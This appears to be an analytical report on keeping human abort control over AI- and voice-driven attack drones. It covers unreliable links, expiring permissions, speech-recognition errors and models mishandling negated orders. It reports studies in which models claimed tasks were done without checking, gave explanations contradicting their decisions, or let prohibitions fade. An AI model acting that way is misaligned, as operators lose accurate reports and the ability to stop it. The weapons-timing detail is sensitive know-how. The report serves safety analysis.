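Suppose the link works only some of the time. The operator sends an abort, and the drone receives it and replies. If the reply is lost, the operator doesn't know whether the drone will attack. The operator could confirm every reply, but then the operator can't tell whether the confirmation arrived.

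Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that two parties cannot guarantee they will act together if their messages may be lost, however many messages they exchange. They usually explain this with a story about two generals camped on either side of a valley, who will win only if they attack together. The generals' messengers have to cross the valley, where the enemy may catch them.

No procedure can guarantee that the two sides agree on an abort over an unreliable link. Suppose one could, and take the version that uses the fewest messages. It must use at least one, because the two sides can't agree on an abort without communicating. The last message may get lost, and its sender can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender must act the same way in both cases. Since the procedure guarantees agreement, the receiver must also act the same way with or without the message. The procedure would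 therefore still work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it already used the fewest possible.

This is less of a problem for aborts than it sounds. The generals need each other because an attack by one alone is a disaster, but a drone that receives a stop order can break off whether or not the operator knows the order arrived. A single message that gets through is therefore enough to stop an attack, provided the designers don't make the drone wait for anything more. Adding a confirmation step turns a problem that one message could solve into one that no number of messages can solve with certainty. Ramos Silva and Burke's server requires a confirmation before it cuts a drone's motors, so a stop order that used that command would need an extra exchange between the model and the server.

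The result matters more when somebody else has to rely on the abort. For example, an operator may want to tell a rescue team that the bridge is safe to cross. A reply confirming that the drone has broken off would settle that. If no reply comes, the operator can't know and has to keep the team back. The result also matters more when several drones must either all attack or all stop, for instance because half an attack would only warn the enemy.

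A reply may also confirm only that a command was received, not that it was carried out. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model controls ten simulated drones. The software acknowledges each request for an action at once, and the model has to check the drone's state later to confirm whether the action happened. The team added reminders because models sometimes treated a task as complete without checking, or tried to end the mission with drones still in the air. Operators could similarly mistake a sent abort for a completed one if an interface marked "abort sent" and "drone has broken off" with the same green tick.

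### Repeating the order

Certainty is out of reach, but high probability isn't. If each transmission gets through with probability p, and each one succeeds or fails independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n transmissions arrives is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 70% chance of success (p = 0.7), at least one of five attempts succeeds 99.8% of the time. Software can resend a short coded command many times a second, so the extra attempts take almost no time. Repeating a spoken sentence is much slower, because each repetition takes the operator another two seconds and requires another pass through the model.

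Repeating a command helps only when messages get lost. If the model has turned "stop" into the wrong command, sending that command five times makes the drone more likely to obey it. Repeating "abort" does no harm, but sending "move the target 100 metres east" five times might move it 500 metres, unless the software numbers its orders and ignores copies.

The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that messages are lost independently. Jamming tends to block every message for as long as it lasts. The table compares two links that each deliver 70% of single messages. One loses messages independently at random. The other delivers every message 70% of the time and is blocked for the remaining 30%, and all repeats of a message fall within the same clear or blocked period.

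| Transmissions | Random losses | Blocked 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.70 |

Testing single messages would not distinguish a link that loses messages at random from one that is sometimes blocked for every attempt, but repeating a message helps only on the first. Real links probably mix both kinds of loss. If a link is blocked with probability j, and otherwise each message independently gets through with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is (1 − j) × (1 − (1 − p)^n). This cannot exceed 1 − j, however often the operator tries.

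Spreading the repeats over a longer period helps if the jamming is intermittent, but the weapon flies another 500 metres during a ten-second wait. Defenders also have most reason to jam near whatever they are defending, so they are likely to block the link just as the weapon nears its target. Repeats also fail if a steep dive cuts a satellite connection, because the dive blocks the second message as well as the first.

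### Twenty drones

An abort order may be reliable enough for one drone but not for a swarm. If each of 20 drones independently receives the order with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. At least one drone therefore attacks anyway nearly one time in five. With 40 drones, the chance that all of them stop is about 0.67.

To bring the chance that all 20 drones in a swarm stop back to 99%, each drone must receive the order with a probability of 99.95%. If losses are independent, sending the order twice is enough. Each drone then misses both copies once in 10,000 times, and the chance that all 20 stop rises to 99.8%.

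If jamming cuts off either the whole swarm or none of it, all 20 drones receive the order 99% of the time, compared with 82% when the links fail independently. But in the remaining 1% all 20 attack. The average number of drones that miss the order is the same in both cases, 0.2 per order. For a target with many civilians nearby, a rare attack by the whole swarm may be worse than more frequent attacks by single drones.

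Sending the order to drones one at a time also adds delay. If software took 211 milliseconds to command each of 20 drones, the last would get its command about four seconds after the first, having flown another 200 metres. A single broadcast to all of them avoids this. Iannoli and colleagues gave some of their models a tool that sends movement commands to several drones in one call, after seeing that long strings of separate calls led to bookkeeping errors.

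A recall is even more demanding, because every drone has to complete an action. In one of Iannoli and colleagues' missions, ten drones had to spread out over an area, then land and switch off. GPT-5.2 often got them to their positions but succeeded in only 20% of runs, mostly because it failed to land and switch off all the drones. The drones carried no weapons and had a working simulated link, so radio loss would add to the difficulty.

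### Permission that expires

All the problems so far arise from designing the weapon to carry on when it receives no signal. Designers can reverse this with expiring permission. The weapon may then attack only while it holds a recent permission from its operator, who must keep renewing it. If the renewals stop for any reason, the permission lapses and the weapon breaks off. Computer network engineers use the same idea and call it a lease.

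If the munition needs continually renewed permission to attack, the operator can stop it without getting a stop order through. If each permission lasts two seconds from when the operator's equipment sends it, the operator might take 1 second to notice a problem and 0.5 seconds to release the button that keeps permissions going out. The last permission then takes up to 2 seconds to expire, and the munition takes 2 seconds to turn away. At 50 metres a second, it travels up to 275 metres in those 5.5 seconds, even with the radio link dead. This is worse than the 200 metres for a stop button on a working link, but the operator can still send an ordinary stop message, and whichever takes effect first stops the attack.

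Expiring permission also avoids part of the two generals problem. The operator can't be sure which renewals arrived, but knows when the last one was sent. Once that renewal has expired, the operator knows the drone has no permission to attack, even if the drone sends no reply. This requires the clocks and the onboard software to work properly. The permission must also run from the time of sending, because a renewal that arrived late would otherwise expire later than the operator expects.

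A language model shouldn't keep the time. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to take off, hover for about ten seconds and land. In 110 simulated flights, the hover lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 flights were within two seconds of the requested time. The models had no clock, so they waited by checking the drone's status repeatedly. A timer in the autopilot or the warhead's safety device is cheap and doesn't have this problem.

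Somebody also has to decide what counts as a renewal. If software renews the permission automatically whenever the link is up, the system protects against a broken link but not against an operator who has looked away or is struggling to find the right words. A button that the operator must hold down protects better, but it occupies a hand, and keeping the hands free was one of the main reasons for giving orders by voice.

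Making a weapon stop when it receives no signal is a considerable military disadvantage, because an enemy who can cut the link can stop the attack. Target lock solves this problem for Ukraine. With this rule, an army that loses its signal before impact as often as Zhluktenko describes would waste many of its drones. The constant renewals also require constant radio transmission, which can help an enemy find the operator.

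Even when nobody is interfering with the link, lost messages would cancel some strikes by accident. Suppose the operator's equipment sends a renewal every half second, each one arrives with probability 0.7, and the permission lapses after four misses in a row. Over a ten-second approach, about one attack in ten would then break off unnecessarily. Allowing six misses cuts this to less than one in a hundred, but it adds a second to the time needed to stop, in which the drone travels another 50 metres. The arithmetic for 20 drones still applies to a swarm, except that a drone that misses a message now drops out of an attack it should have joined.

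As a compromise, a weapon could require fresh permission until it is too close to the target for a stop order to work, then finish on its own guidance. With a four-second time budget, a button press comes too late if the problem appears within 200 metres of the target, so the operator would give up almost no real control. Jamming or a dropped satellite connection in the final four seconds would no longer stop the attack, which may cover a good share of the cases for which Ukraine uses target lock. For an operator who can only speak, the distance is 450 metres, and the weapon would be beyond recall for nine seconds.

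## Hearing a spoken stop order correctly

Even over a perfect radio link, a spoken stop order fails if the software transcribes it incorrectly. Pilots and controllers had the same trouble understanding each other long before anyone gave orders to software, and they dealt with it mostly by restricting what people may say.

### How people call off an attack or a take-off

In close air support, aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops, and a controller on the ground can call off each attack. The controller uses one fixed word, "abort", and by convention says it three times. The repetition gives a pilot who misses the first "abort" two more chances to hear it, and distinguishes the order from most other messages.

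An enemy who has found the frequency can also say "abort", so pilots and controllers authenticate each other with a challenge and a reply. The NATO check-in form in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Close Air Support* also includes an abort code, which the arriving pilot gives the controller. The form for hostile areas keeps the authentication but omits the abort code, perhaps because an eavesdropper could copy anything said at check-in.

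This procedure was made for weapons that are still on the aircraft. *Multiservice tactical brevity code*, an online list of American military radio words, defines "abort" as ending an attack before weapons release. A loitering munition in its dive is already past that point. American doctrine has started to cover aborts after launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on close air support, *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, lists "post launch abort considerations" among the additions since its 2009 edition.

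The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the stop phrases for civil aviation. In the phrase for an aircraft already accelerating down the runway, as reproduced by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, the controller says the call sign and "stop immediately", then repeats both. For an aircraft that hasn't moved yet, *Phraseology to Stop Take Off*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, gives "hold position, cancel take-off, I say again cancel take-off", followed by the reason. The call sign identifies the aircraft that must stop, so that other crews don't brake and the intended crew doesn't assume the order is for somebody else.

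Controllers also avoid words that could be mistaken for a go-ahead. According to SKYbrary's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide*, they say "take-off" only when clearing an aircraft to take off, and use "departure" the rest of the time. A crew waiting at the runway might otherwise hear only part of a sentence containing "take-off" and start to take off. "Cancel take-off" has to include the word, but "hold position" comes first and the repetition makes it less likely that a crew hears only "take-off".

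Read-back guards against mishearing. *AIRHILT* (2025) describes a routine in which the pilot repeats the instruction, the controller corrects any mistakes, and the pilot then carries it out. This works because the controller knows what the order was and can hear any error in the repetition. Read-back is too slow when a crew has to brake at once, so in that case the crew should obey before replying.

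A stop order can fail even between trained people on a working radio. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A18-04* describes an incident at Toronto's main airport in which an aircraft that had landed on one runway was about to stray onto the next, where another was taking off. The controller told the first aircraft to stop and the second to abort its take-off. The second crew didn't recognise the order, because the wording was unfamiliar and the controller didn't repeat it the way they were used to. They took off and flew over the intersection. Nobody was hurt, because the first aircraft had stopped short of the runway.

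The Board wanted wording that would grab a busy crew's attention. NAV CANADA, which runs Canada's air traffic control, considered ICAO's "stop immediately" but rejected it. Pilots had said that "stop" is an everyday order on taxiways, so a crew on the runway might waste time wondering whether it was meant for them. Since July 2019, Canadian controllers have had to say "abort" four times and the call sign twice.

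### How software picks the words

Speech-recognition software looks for the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound X. By Bayes' rule,

P(W | X) ∝ P(X | W) × P(W)

A speech recognizer chooses words based on how well they fit the sound and how likely anyone is to say them. Many recent systems combine the two in one network, which writes the text piece by piece and scores each piece using both the sound and the text so far. With or without this design, the system may choose a likely phrase over a less likely one that fits the sound better.

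In the earlier mission, two drones were sent to a bridge and two to a truck. The operator says, "Drones one and two must not hit the bridge, and drones three and four carry on with the truck." The "not" is short, and an operator in a hurry may not stress it. To use invented numbers, suppose the sound still fits the sentence with "not" three times as well as the sentence without it. The software also has the mission plan, in which drones 1 and 2 do hit the bridge, and from that context alone it rates the wording without "not" as five times as likely. The wrong version then scores higher, by five to three, and the transcript reads "drones one and two must hit the bridge".

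The operator meant to spare the bridge, but the transcript reads as a second order to destroy it. The sentence is grammatical and matches the mission already under way, so there is no obvious reason for the language model that receives it to request confirmation.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) reports a real error of this kind. A speaker in a design meeting said "leave out the number buttons", and the software transcribed it as "We have the number buttons". The researchers' system corrected the error by asking the speaker what came before "the number". This is another form of read-back, and it takes just as long, which matters when a weapon is diving.

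Speech recognition software can also write words that nobody said. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) counts two kinds of invented text: words written for a recording without speech, and a short stock phrase in place of everything the speaker said. It also notes that a word may be lost before recognition starts, for example when speech-detection software cuts the recording in the wrong place. If an operator says "don't hit the bridge" and the system misses the first word, it will record an order to attack.

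The way developers feed sound to speech recognition software can greatly affect how much text it invents. *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely available systems on 27 German interviews. One of OpenAI's Whisper models inserted 24.5 invented passages an hour when it processed whole recordings, because it used its own earlier text as a guide and carried repetitions across the silences. When other software first cut the recordings into stretches of speech, the same model inserted one an hour. If an operator watches in silence for ten minutes and then shouts, a badly configured system could insert invented text during that silence.

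### Noise, radio, stress and accents

The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. All the figures below come from civilian speech, since nobody seems to have published any for stop orders to weapons.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven versions of speech recognition software on people with various accents asking a bank about their spending. Their average error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 11.8% with background noise and 12.9% at telephone quality, the condition closest to a field radio. It rose to 20.0% when other people were talking, and to 28.6% when poor devices were combined with a faint voice. Command posts are rarely quiet, so the 20% figure may be more relevant than the 6%.

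Air traffic radio is an even closer comparison. *ASTRA* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which a version of Whisper trained on controllers' speech got 1.19% of words wrong on one collection of simulated recordings and 16.74% wrong on another collection recorded from real traffic. Testing a voice-controlled weapon only in a simulator could easily give a misleadingly low error rate. Interruptions in the signal can also increase errors. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), one system's error rate rose from 13.61% on clean speech to 31.42% when parts of the signal were missing.

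Stress is the least well measured source of recognition errors. People in a hurry talk fast, and when *PAREDA* (2026) sped up recordings by half, Whisper's error rate rose from about 18% to 26% for Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% for Indian speakers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that laughter and excitement caused more errors than agitated speech with negative emotion, which is mildly reassuring. But the speakers in these studies weren't under fire, and speeding up a recording doesn't reproduce a frightened voice.

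How well a speech recognition system handles an accent can depend heavily on how it receives the audio. In a test by Haq and colleagues, one system got 22.2% of words wrong for Scottish speakers, against about 13% for the other groups, when it received the audio in one-second pieces. When it received whole recordings, its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4%, similar to the rate for the other groups. A voice-controlled weapon would need to receive audio in something like the short pieces, because it can't wait for a long recording to end.

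In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Whisper and another system transcribed noisy speech more accurately than human annotators did, and cleaning up the noise beforehand made the results worse. But pilots and controllers get much of their reliability from call signs, repetition and read-back, so a designer who replaces the pilot with good recognition software and drops those habits loses that protection.

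### How often software loses a "not"

Seven of the speech recognition systems that Schrottenbacher and colleagues tested caught between 87% and 93% of negation words in recordings already cut into stretches of speech, so even the best missed about one in fourteen. They list negations among the words where errors concentrate, but their figures imply that the same systems got 90 to 93% of all words right. Software therefore seems to lose a "not" about as often as any other word, or slightly more often, but losing it is dangerous because it can reverse the meaning of the sentence. English could be worse than German, because English speakers often say only the "n't" of "don't" where German has a full separate word, *nicht*.

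This software also often misses one-word utterances, such as a shouted "Stop!" Every system lost 13 to 23% of the one-word lines, which were mostly ratings, "yes" and "no". The systems that worked on separate stretches of speech lost at most 1% of lines with ten or more words.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured the effect of noise on 272 simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Mild background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54% to 17.25%. But a language model wrote medical notes from the transcripts, and the share of notes that were unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. Louder noise raised the word error rate to only 20.63%, while the share of conversations with at least one reversed negation rose from 19% to 40%. In one, a patient who said "I don't see" a rash was transcribed as saying "I see" it. The conversations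 lasted over eleven minutes on average, so the risk for a single sentence is far lower than 40%, and the comparison between quiet and noise is more useful than the figure itself.

### Why the overall rate is a poor guide

The order about the bridge and the truck has 19 words. If a transcript drops "not", it reverses half of the order, but its word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, is only 1/19, or about 5%. Dropping both instances of "the" and the "and" in each pair of drone numbers doesn't change the meaning, yet it gives an error rate four times as high (4/19, or about 21%).

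Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, propose grading errors by consequence instead. The lowest grade covers errors that change only the wording, the middle grade covers those that change how a listener takes the message but not the outcome, and the highest covers those that change what somebody decides or does. Mishearing "depart at fifteen" as "depart at fifty" gets only one word wrong but can have a large effect. Haq and colleagues found that software similarly misheard "60" days as "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant confidently answered the wrong question.

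An average error rate also doesn't show how bad the worst transcripts are. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) looked at live air traffic recordings whose transcripts had an average error rate of 26.8%. In 9% of the transcripts, more than 60% of the words were wrong.

Across Haq and colleagues' systems, the overall rate had a correlation of −0.93 with the share of requests the assistant handled correctly. A buyer can therefore use it to choose between products, but not to estimate how many stop orders will get lost. To show with 95% confidence that a system loses fewer than one in a hundred, a developer would need about 300 stop orders in a row without a failure, in realistic noise and with the accents of the people who will use it. Even then, a language model can misread a "not" that appears in the transcript.

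### Listening for a few fixed words

A fixed-word detector scores each short stretch of sound against a list of words, without transcribing it, and reacts when a score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer orders but reacts to more sounds that aren't orders.

Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, built a spoken-command recogniser for drones that prune pine trees, with ten command words including "stop". The microphone is on the drone, so "stop" doesn't depend on a radio link. They tested it on recorded words mixed with noise from a drone that wasn't in the training data, and set the threshold to allow one false alarm per hour of rotor noise. One of their better versions detected 85.5% of the commands when voice and rotors were equally powerful, and 59.7% when the rotors were ten times as powerful. It takes about 200 milliseconds to react.

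Other sounds were a bigger problem than the rotors. At the normal setting, the detectors reacted 25 to 50 times an hour to real noises such as alarms and footsteps, and more than 100 times an hour to people talking nearby. Some of those people said command words, so the second figure overstates the errors. Adding such sounds to the training data roughly halved both rates.

| | Open transcription | Fixed-word detector |
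|---|---|---|
| Missed | 13–23% of one-word lines in interviews (Schrottenbacher and colleagues) | About 15% of commands in rotor noise as powerful as the voice, 40% in noise ten times as powerful (Lin and colleagues) |
| False | 1 to 1.6 invented passages an hour on separate stretches of speech, up to 24.5 on whole recordings | 1 an hour on rotor noise, 25–50 on other sounds |

The two columns come from very different tests, and the detector's was much harder. An operator kilometres from an attack drone would speak into a headset, away from the rotors, though possibly near engines, gunfire and other people shouting. A false detection by a system that recognises only "abort" can at worst stop an attack by mistake, whereas an invented sentence could contain any order.

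Whether a mistaken stop is acceptable depends on the vehicle. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, count an unintended abort as a catastrophic failure, and one of their test faults turns "report" into "abort". Their system therefore asks for confirmation of every abort, regardless of the software's confidence. That makes sense for inspection drones, but on a munition that can be waved off, a mistaken abort usually wastes only one pass and some battery, while waiting for confirmation could use up the seconds in which the order still works.

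Their results also show how often a system can get full sentences wrong. They used synthetic voices in eleven accents, with open transcription followed by a small language model that corrects words that sound alike. In noise, the system got the action right in 84.64% of cases, but both the action and the drone right in only 62.85%. Typical errors were "drone too" for "drone two" and "team read" for "team red". "Abort, all drones" contains no numbers or colours, so it avoids at least these errors.

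The habit of saying "abort" three times would also help a detector. If it catches each word with probability 0.855, and the misses are independent, it catches at least one of the three 99.7% of the time. A designer could instead require it to detect two of the three within two seconds. It would then catch the order about 94% of the time, and 40 random false alarms an hour would fall to about one, because two would have to occur almost together. But one burst of gunfire may cover all three words, as jamming may on the radio link, and a nearby conversation may trigger several false alarms in a row. Waiting for the second word also takes perhaps half a second, during which the weapon travels 25 metres at the speed used earlier.

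A detector reacts only to the words on its list. If an operator who has learned to say "abort" shouts "no, no, leave it!" under pressure, the detector does not react, and the stop order depends on the transcription and the language model both being right.

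## Negated orders: "do not strike"

Even if the speech software gets every word right, including the "not" that it sometimes drops, the language model still has to act on that "not". How hard this is depends on how the operator phrases the order.

A bare stop order, such as "abort", names no target and contains no "not", so the model only has to match it to one function. A prohibition, such as "do not strike the bridge", names the thing to spare but does not specify what the drones should do instead. An exclusion, such as "strike everything except the bridge", is an order to attack, so the model has to work out which targets are left and send the drones to those.

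An operator who protects a bridge with a prohibition or an exclusion has to name the bridge. Experiments on robots suggest that naming an object can be enough to send a robot towards it.

### NegaBench

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced NegaBench, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language-action models follow instructions that rule something out. These models take camera images and a text instruction and output a robot's movements. A drone with such a model on board could act on the operator's sentence without first writing a plan. NegaBench has ten scenarios in five categories, in which a simulated two-armed robot handles food, cups, bottles and similar objects.

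A run counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task and respects the exclusion. For "pick up the drink that is not red", the robot must pick up the green drink. It fails if it picks up the red one or picks up nothing. Each scenario also has matching instructions without a negation, such as "pick up the drink that is red", to test whether the robot can handle the objects at all. The team ran each instruction 100 times, using only starting positions from which a scripted controller could finish the task.

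The table gives the results for π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, after training on ordinary instructions only.

| Category | Example | Success on ordinary instructions | Success on negated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Place any food except the chips on the plate" | 91.59% | 3.50% |
| Attribute | "Pick up the drink that is not red" | 88.00% | 0.50% |
| Comparison | "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" | 89.00% | 7.00% |
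| Goal | "Pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | 96.00% | 0.00% |
| Several at once | "Pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | 99.25% | 2.00% |
| Average | | 92.77% | 2.60% |

Nvidia's GR00T succeeded on 71.09% of ordinary instructions and 1.05% of negated ones. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, had the highest success rate on negated instructions, at 15.40%, compared with 68.20% on ordinary ones.

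Some of these scores are much worse than chance. In the food scenario, two of the three foods were allowed, so a robot choosing at random would be right about two times in three. π0.5 succeeded only 5% of the time, evidently because it was responding to the wrong part of the sentence.

Li and colleagues don't report how many failed runs broke the exclusion and how many went unfinished. On a weapon, a broken exclusion destroys the bridge, while an unfinished run destroys nothing. Clumsiness can't explain much of the gap, though, because π0.5 failed only about 7% of ordinary instructions, and in the failed runs the team illustrates, the robot does what it was told to avoid.

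The same thing happened on a real robot arm, where π0.5 succeeded in 91.6% of ordinary trials and 12.4% of negated ones (31 of 250). It failed all 50 times when told to put a bowl in the microwave but not the stainless-steel one, and succeeded 17 times out of 50 when told to hand over a piece of tableware but not the knife. It succeeded only once in 50 trials when told to clear everything off a table into a cabinet except a diamond, the instruction closest to "strike everything except the bridge".

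### Why naming an object attracts the robot

A vision-language-action model divides each camera image into patches and represents each patch, and each word of the instruction, as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates each list using information from the others. A final component, the action generator, uses the result to compute a movement.

Li and colleagues tested which route the words take through a model. They gave it the same scene with two ordinary instructions, one for the permitted object and one for the forbidden object, and measured how much the movements differed. Then they blocked one route at a time. Preventing the action generator from drawing on the words directly hardly changed the difference in the deeper layers. The difference fell almost to zero when the image patches could not draw on the words, so the robot moved much the same way whichever object the instruction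 called for.

The words therefore steer the robot mainly by changing how the model represents the image. "Apple" makes the patches that show the apple stand out, and the action generator moves the arm towards what stands out. If "not" does too little to weaken this effect, "not the apple" sends the arm to the apple. The blocking experiment doesn't prove this last step, because it compared only instructions without negation, but a weak effect of "not" would explain how the scores could fall so far below chance.

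If a drone built this way already had the bridge as its target, an order not to strike it would seem to have had no effect. If the drone were still choosing between targets, the order could be worse than sending none, because it would draw the drone's attention to a bridge it might otherwise not have chosen.

Models that only match pictures to text have a similar weakness. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses the right description of a picture from four. On one collection of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description stated what the picture contained, but 3% of the time when it stated what was missing. Models of this type often represent "a dog" and "no dog" almost identically. Larger versions, with up to 632 million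 parameters, did no better.

A munition that searched for targets by matching camera images to a description might therefore treat "trucks with no red cross" much like "trucks with a red cross". CLIP is old and small by current standards, but newer work hasn't removed the problem. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations in how 20 models that answer questions about pictures handle negation, and their performance first fell and then rose as the models got larger. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes negation as unresolved despite several attempts to train models on captions that contain it.

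### Three remedies for robots

Li and colleagues compared three ways of making π0.5 follow negated instructions.

| Remedy | Negated instructions | Ordinary instructions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60% | 92.77% | None |
| Training on negated examples | 88.60% | 91.41% | 800 extra demonstrations, 180 hours of training |
| Added layers (NegaAlign) | 88.45% | 92.51% | 4.6 hours of training |
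| Rewriting by a second model | 55.70% | 71.58% | An extra model call before each batch of movements |

As a first remedy, the team recorded demonstrations of the robot following negated instructions and trained the model on them together with the ordinary demonstrations.

NegaAlign, the team's own method, needs no new demonstrations. It adds small trainable layers to the model and leaves everything else unchanged. Training works roughly like this:

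1. Take a scene from an existing demonstration, such as one in which the robot picks up an orange.
2. Run the original model on "pick up the orange" and "pick up the apple", and note which image patches change most between the two.
3. Run the extended model on "pick up one fruit but not the apple", and adjust the added layers until those patches look as they did for "pick up the orange".
4. Teach the layers to switch themselves off when the instruction contains no negation.

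Both halves of the method are necessary. When the team removed the image-patch adjustment, success on negated instructions fell to 21.35%, which supports the idea that the words act through the image. When they replaced the layers with a version that couldn't switch itself off, negated instructions still worked 86.65% of the time, but success on ordinary ones fell to 40.52%. A weapon with that flaw might follow "not the bridge" correctly but fail on "hit the truck".

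In the third remedy, a small two-billion-parameter model rewrote each instruction as a positive command before π0.5 received it. It turned "pick up the drink that is not red" into "pick up the green drink", and π0.5 succeeded 94% of the time on instructions of that kind. But the small model also turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate". The same mistake with a weapon would turn "strike everything except the bridge" into "strike everything". A larger model would probably rewrite instructions more accurately, but it would add more delay.

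The two scores of about 88% are less impressive than they look, because both kinds of training used the same 13 negated instructions that appear in the test. Li and colleagues say they wanted to adapt a model to a given set of instructions, and the scores show that this is possible. The scores don't show how the model would handle a negated instruction it wasn't trained on. An operator under pressure might say "leave the bridge alone" or "anything but the bridge", or might name a building that wasn't included in the training.

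The trained robot makes mistakes even on familiar sentences. With NegaAlign, the real arm succeeded in 88.8% of negated trials. It left the diamond on the table in all 50 trials but failed the knife instruction in 13 of 50.

NegaAlign also needs a positive instruction for every negated one. "One fruit but not the apple" can be restated as "the orange", but "do not strike the bridge" has no specific positive equivalent. Every instruction in the benchmark requires the robot to act, and the team tested neither a pure prohibition nor a bare stop. Designers could train a drone's model to treat a prohibition as a positive instruction, such as circling where it is. This might work well, but the published results don't cover it.

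### Models that plan in text

These were household tasks, and the models were built to move robot arms. Many proposed weapon systems would instead give the operator's sentence to a large language model that plans in text, as DroneServer does. Such a model could handle negation much better, because it doesn't have to use a camera image to turn the sentence into movement.

According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that language models such as GPT-3 were often insensitive to negation, and that larger models could be worse. Training models to follow instructions reduced the problem.

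Language models still often fail to respond to negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the first question correctly, the paper counted any different answer to the second as a change. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they gave the same answer to both questions, such as "Madrid".

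This probably overstates the risk for orders. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typo, whereas "Do not strike the bridge" is a normal sentence with an obvious purpose. A planner that writes out its reasoning before it acts may also do better, and both companies sell stronger models than these two.

In the open models whose confidence the team could measure, a model was more likely to repeat its answer under negation when it was more confident in that answer. Yoon and colleagues found that negation in several of these models works partly by suppressing the original answer, and that in failed cases the suppression was present but too weak. This is still worrying for weapons. If a mission plan already assigns drones 1 and 2 to the bridge, a model may be very confident that they should go there. The plan could therefore make a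 "not" more likely to be lost when an order is interpreted, as well as when it is transcribed.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that open models often answered negated questions wrongly even though some of their internal components processed the negation correctly. Simple shortcuts in the later layers overrode the correct processing, and switching off the components behind these shortcuts greatly improved accuracy.

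If the model already has the information, training should be able to improve how it uses it. Yoon and colleagues trained one open model to correct itself more strongly when it was more confident. The rate at which it changed its answers rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question it had trained on, and from 47% to 85% on five other kinds. The second result is more encouraging than anything in the robot study because the model improved on unfamiliar material.

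Questions about what somebody should do resemble orders more than questions about capitals do. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) put 14 ethical scenarios to 23 models and rephrased each question in four ways. When asked whether the agent should not do something, some models endorsed doing it 80 to 97% of the time. This may be partly because models, like people, get confused about what "yes" means in reply to a negative question. The open-source models, which were small, were 2.2 times as fragile as the commercial ones. This matters for weapons because a model that has to run on local hardware will usually be small.

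Models can also overreact to negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) distinguishes models that ignore a "not" from models that reverse their answer too readily in response to one. A weapon with the second fault might break off its attack when the operator says "do not wait". In the same study, 13% of the human-coded responses contained reasoning that contradicted the model's stated decision. An operator who reads a model's explanation to check that it understood an order could therefore be misled.

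The wording of a negation also affects how accurately models interpret it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy differed greatly between negation with a prefix ("unlikely") and negation with the word "not" ("not likely"). A model's performance on "do not strike the bridge" is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle other sentences with the same meaning.

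### Prohibitions that fade

An operator may give a prohibition at the start of a mission and expect it to hold until the end. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well models keep following rules over a long session. Near the start of a simulated computer-repair job, models received eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as using bullet points.

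Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions at the fifth exchange, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth. It included the incident number every time. A drone system with the same weakness could keep sending every required status report while becoming less likely to obey the order to spare the bridge, and someone who judged it by its reports would not notice the problem.

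The evidence is narrower than the title suggests. Most of the decline came from the bullet-point rule, while the same model obeyed the ban on the word "however" in at least 90% of sessions. Gamage has rule-by-rule results over time for only four of the twelve models, and one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected. Once a model breaks the bullet-point rule, its own bullet points also stay in its context for the rest of the session, and it may copy them. Nobody knows whether an order not to attack something would fade like a formatting rule.

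Gamage recommends restating prohibitions regularly, every seven to ten exchanges for the two models that declined most clearly. Software could do this for the operator by attaching the current list to every message it sends to the model, though the model would then have slightly more text to process.

### Taking the "not" out of the model's hands

A text planner has a large advantage over a vision-language-action model because its plan can be checked before anything moves. If the operator says "everything except the bridge" and the task list still contains the bridge, ordinary software can catch the mistake. A vision-language-action model outputs only movements, so the first sign of a mistake may be a drone turning towards the bridge.

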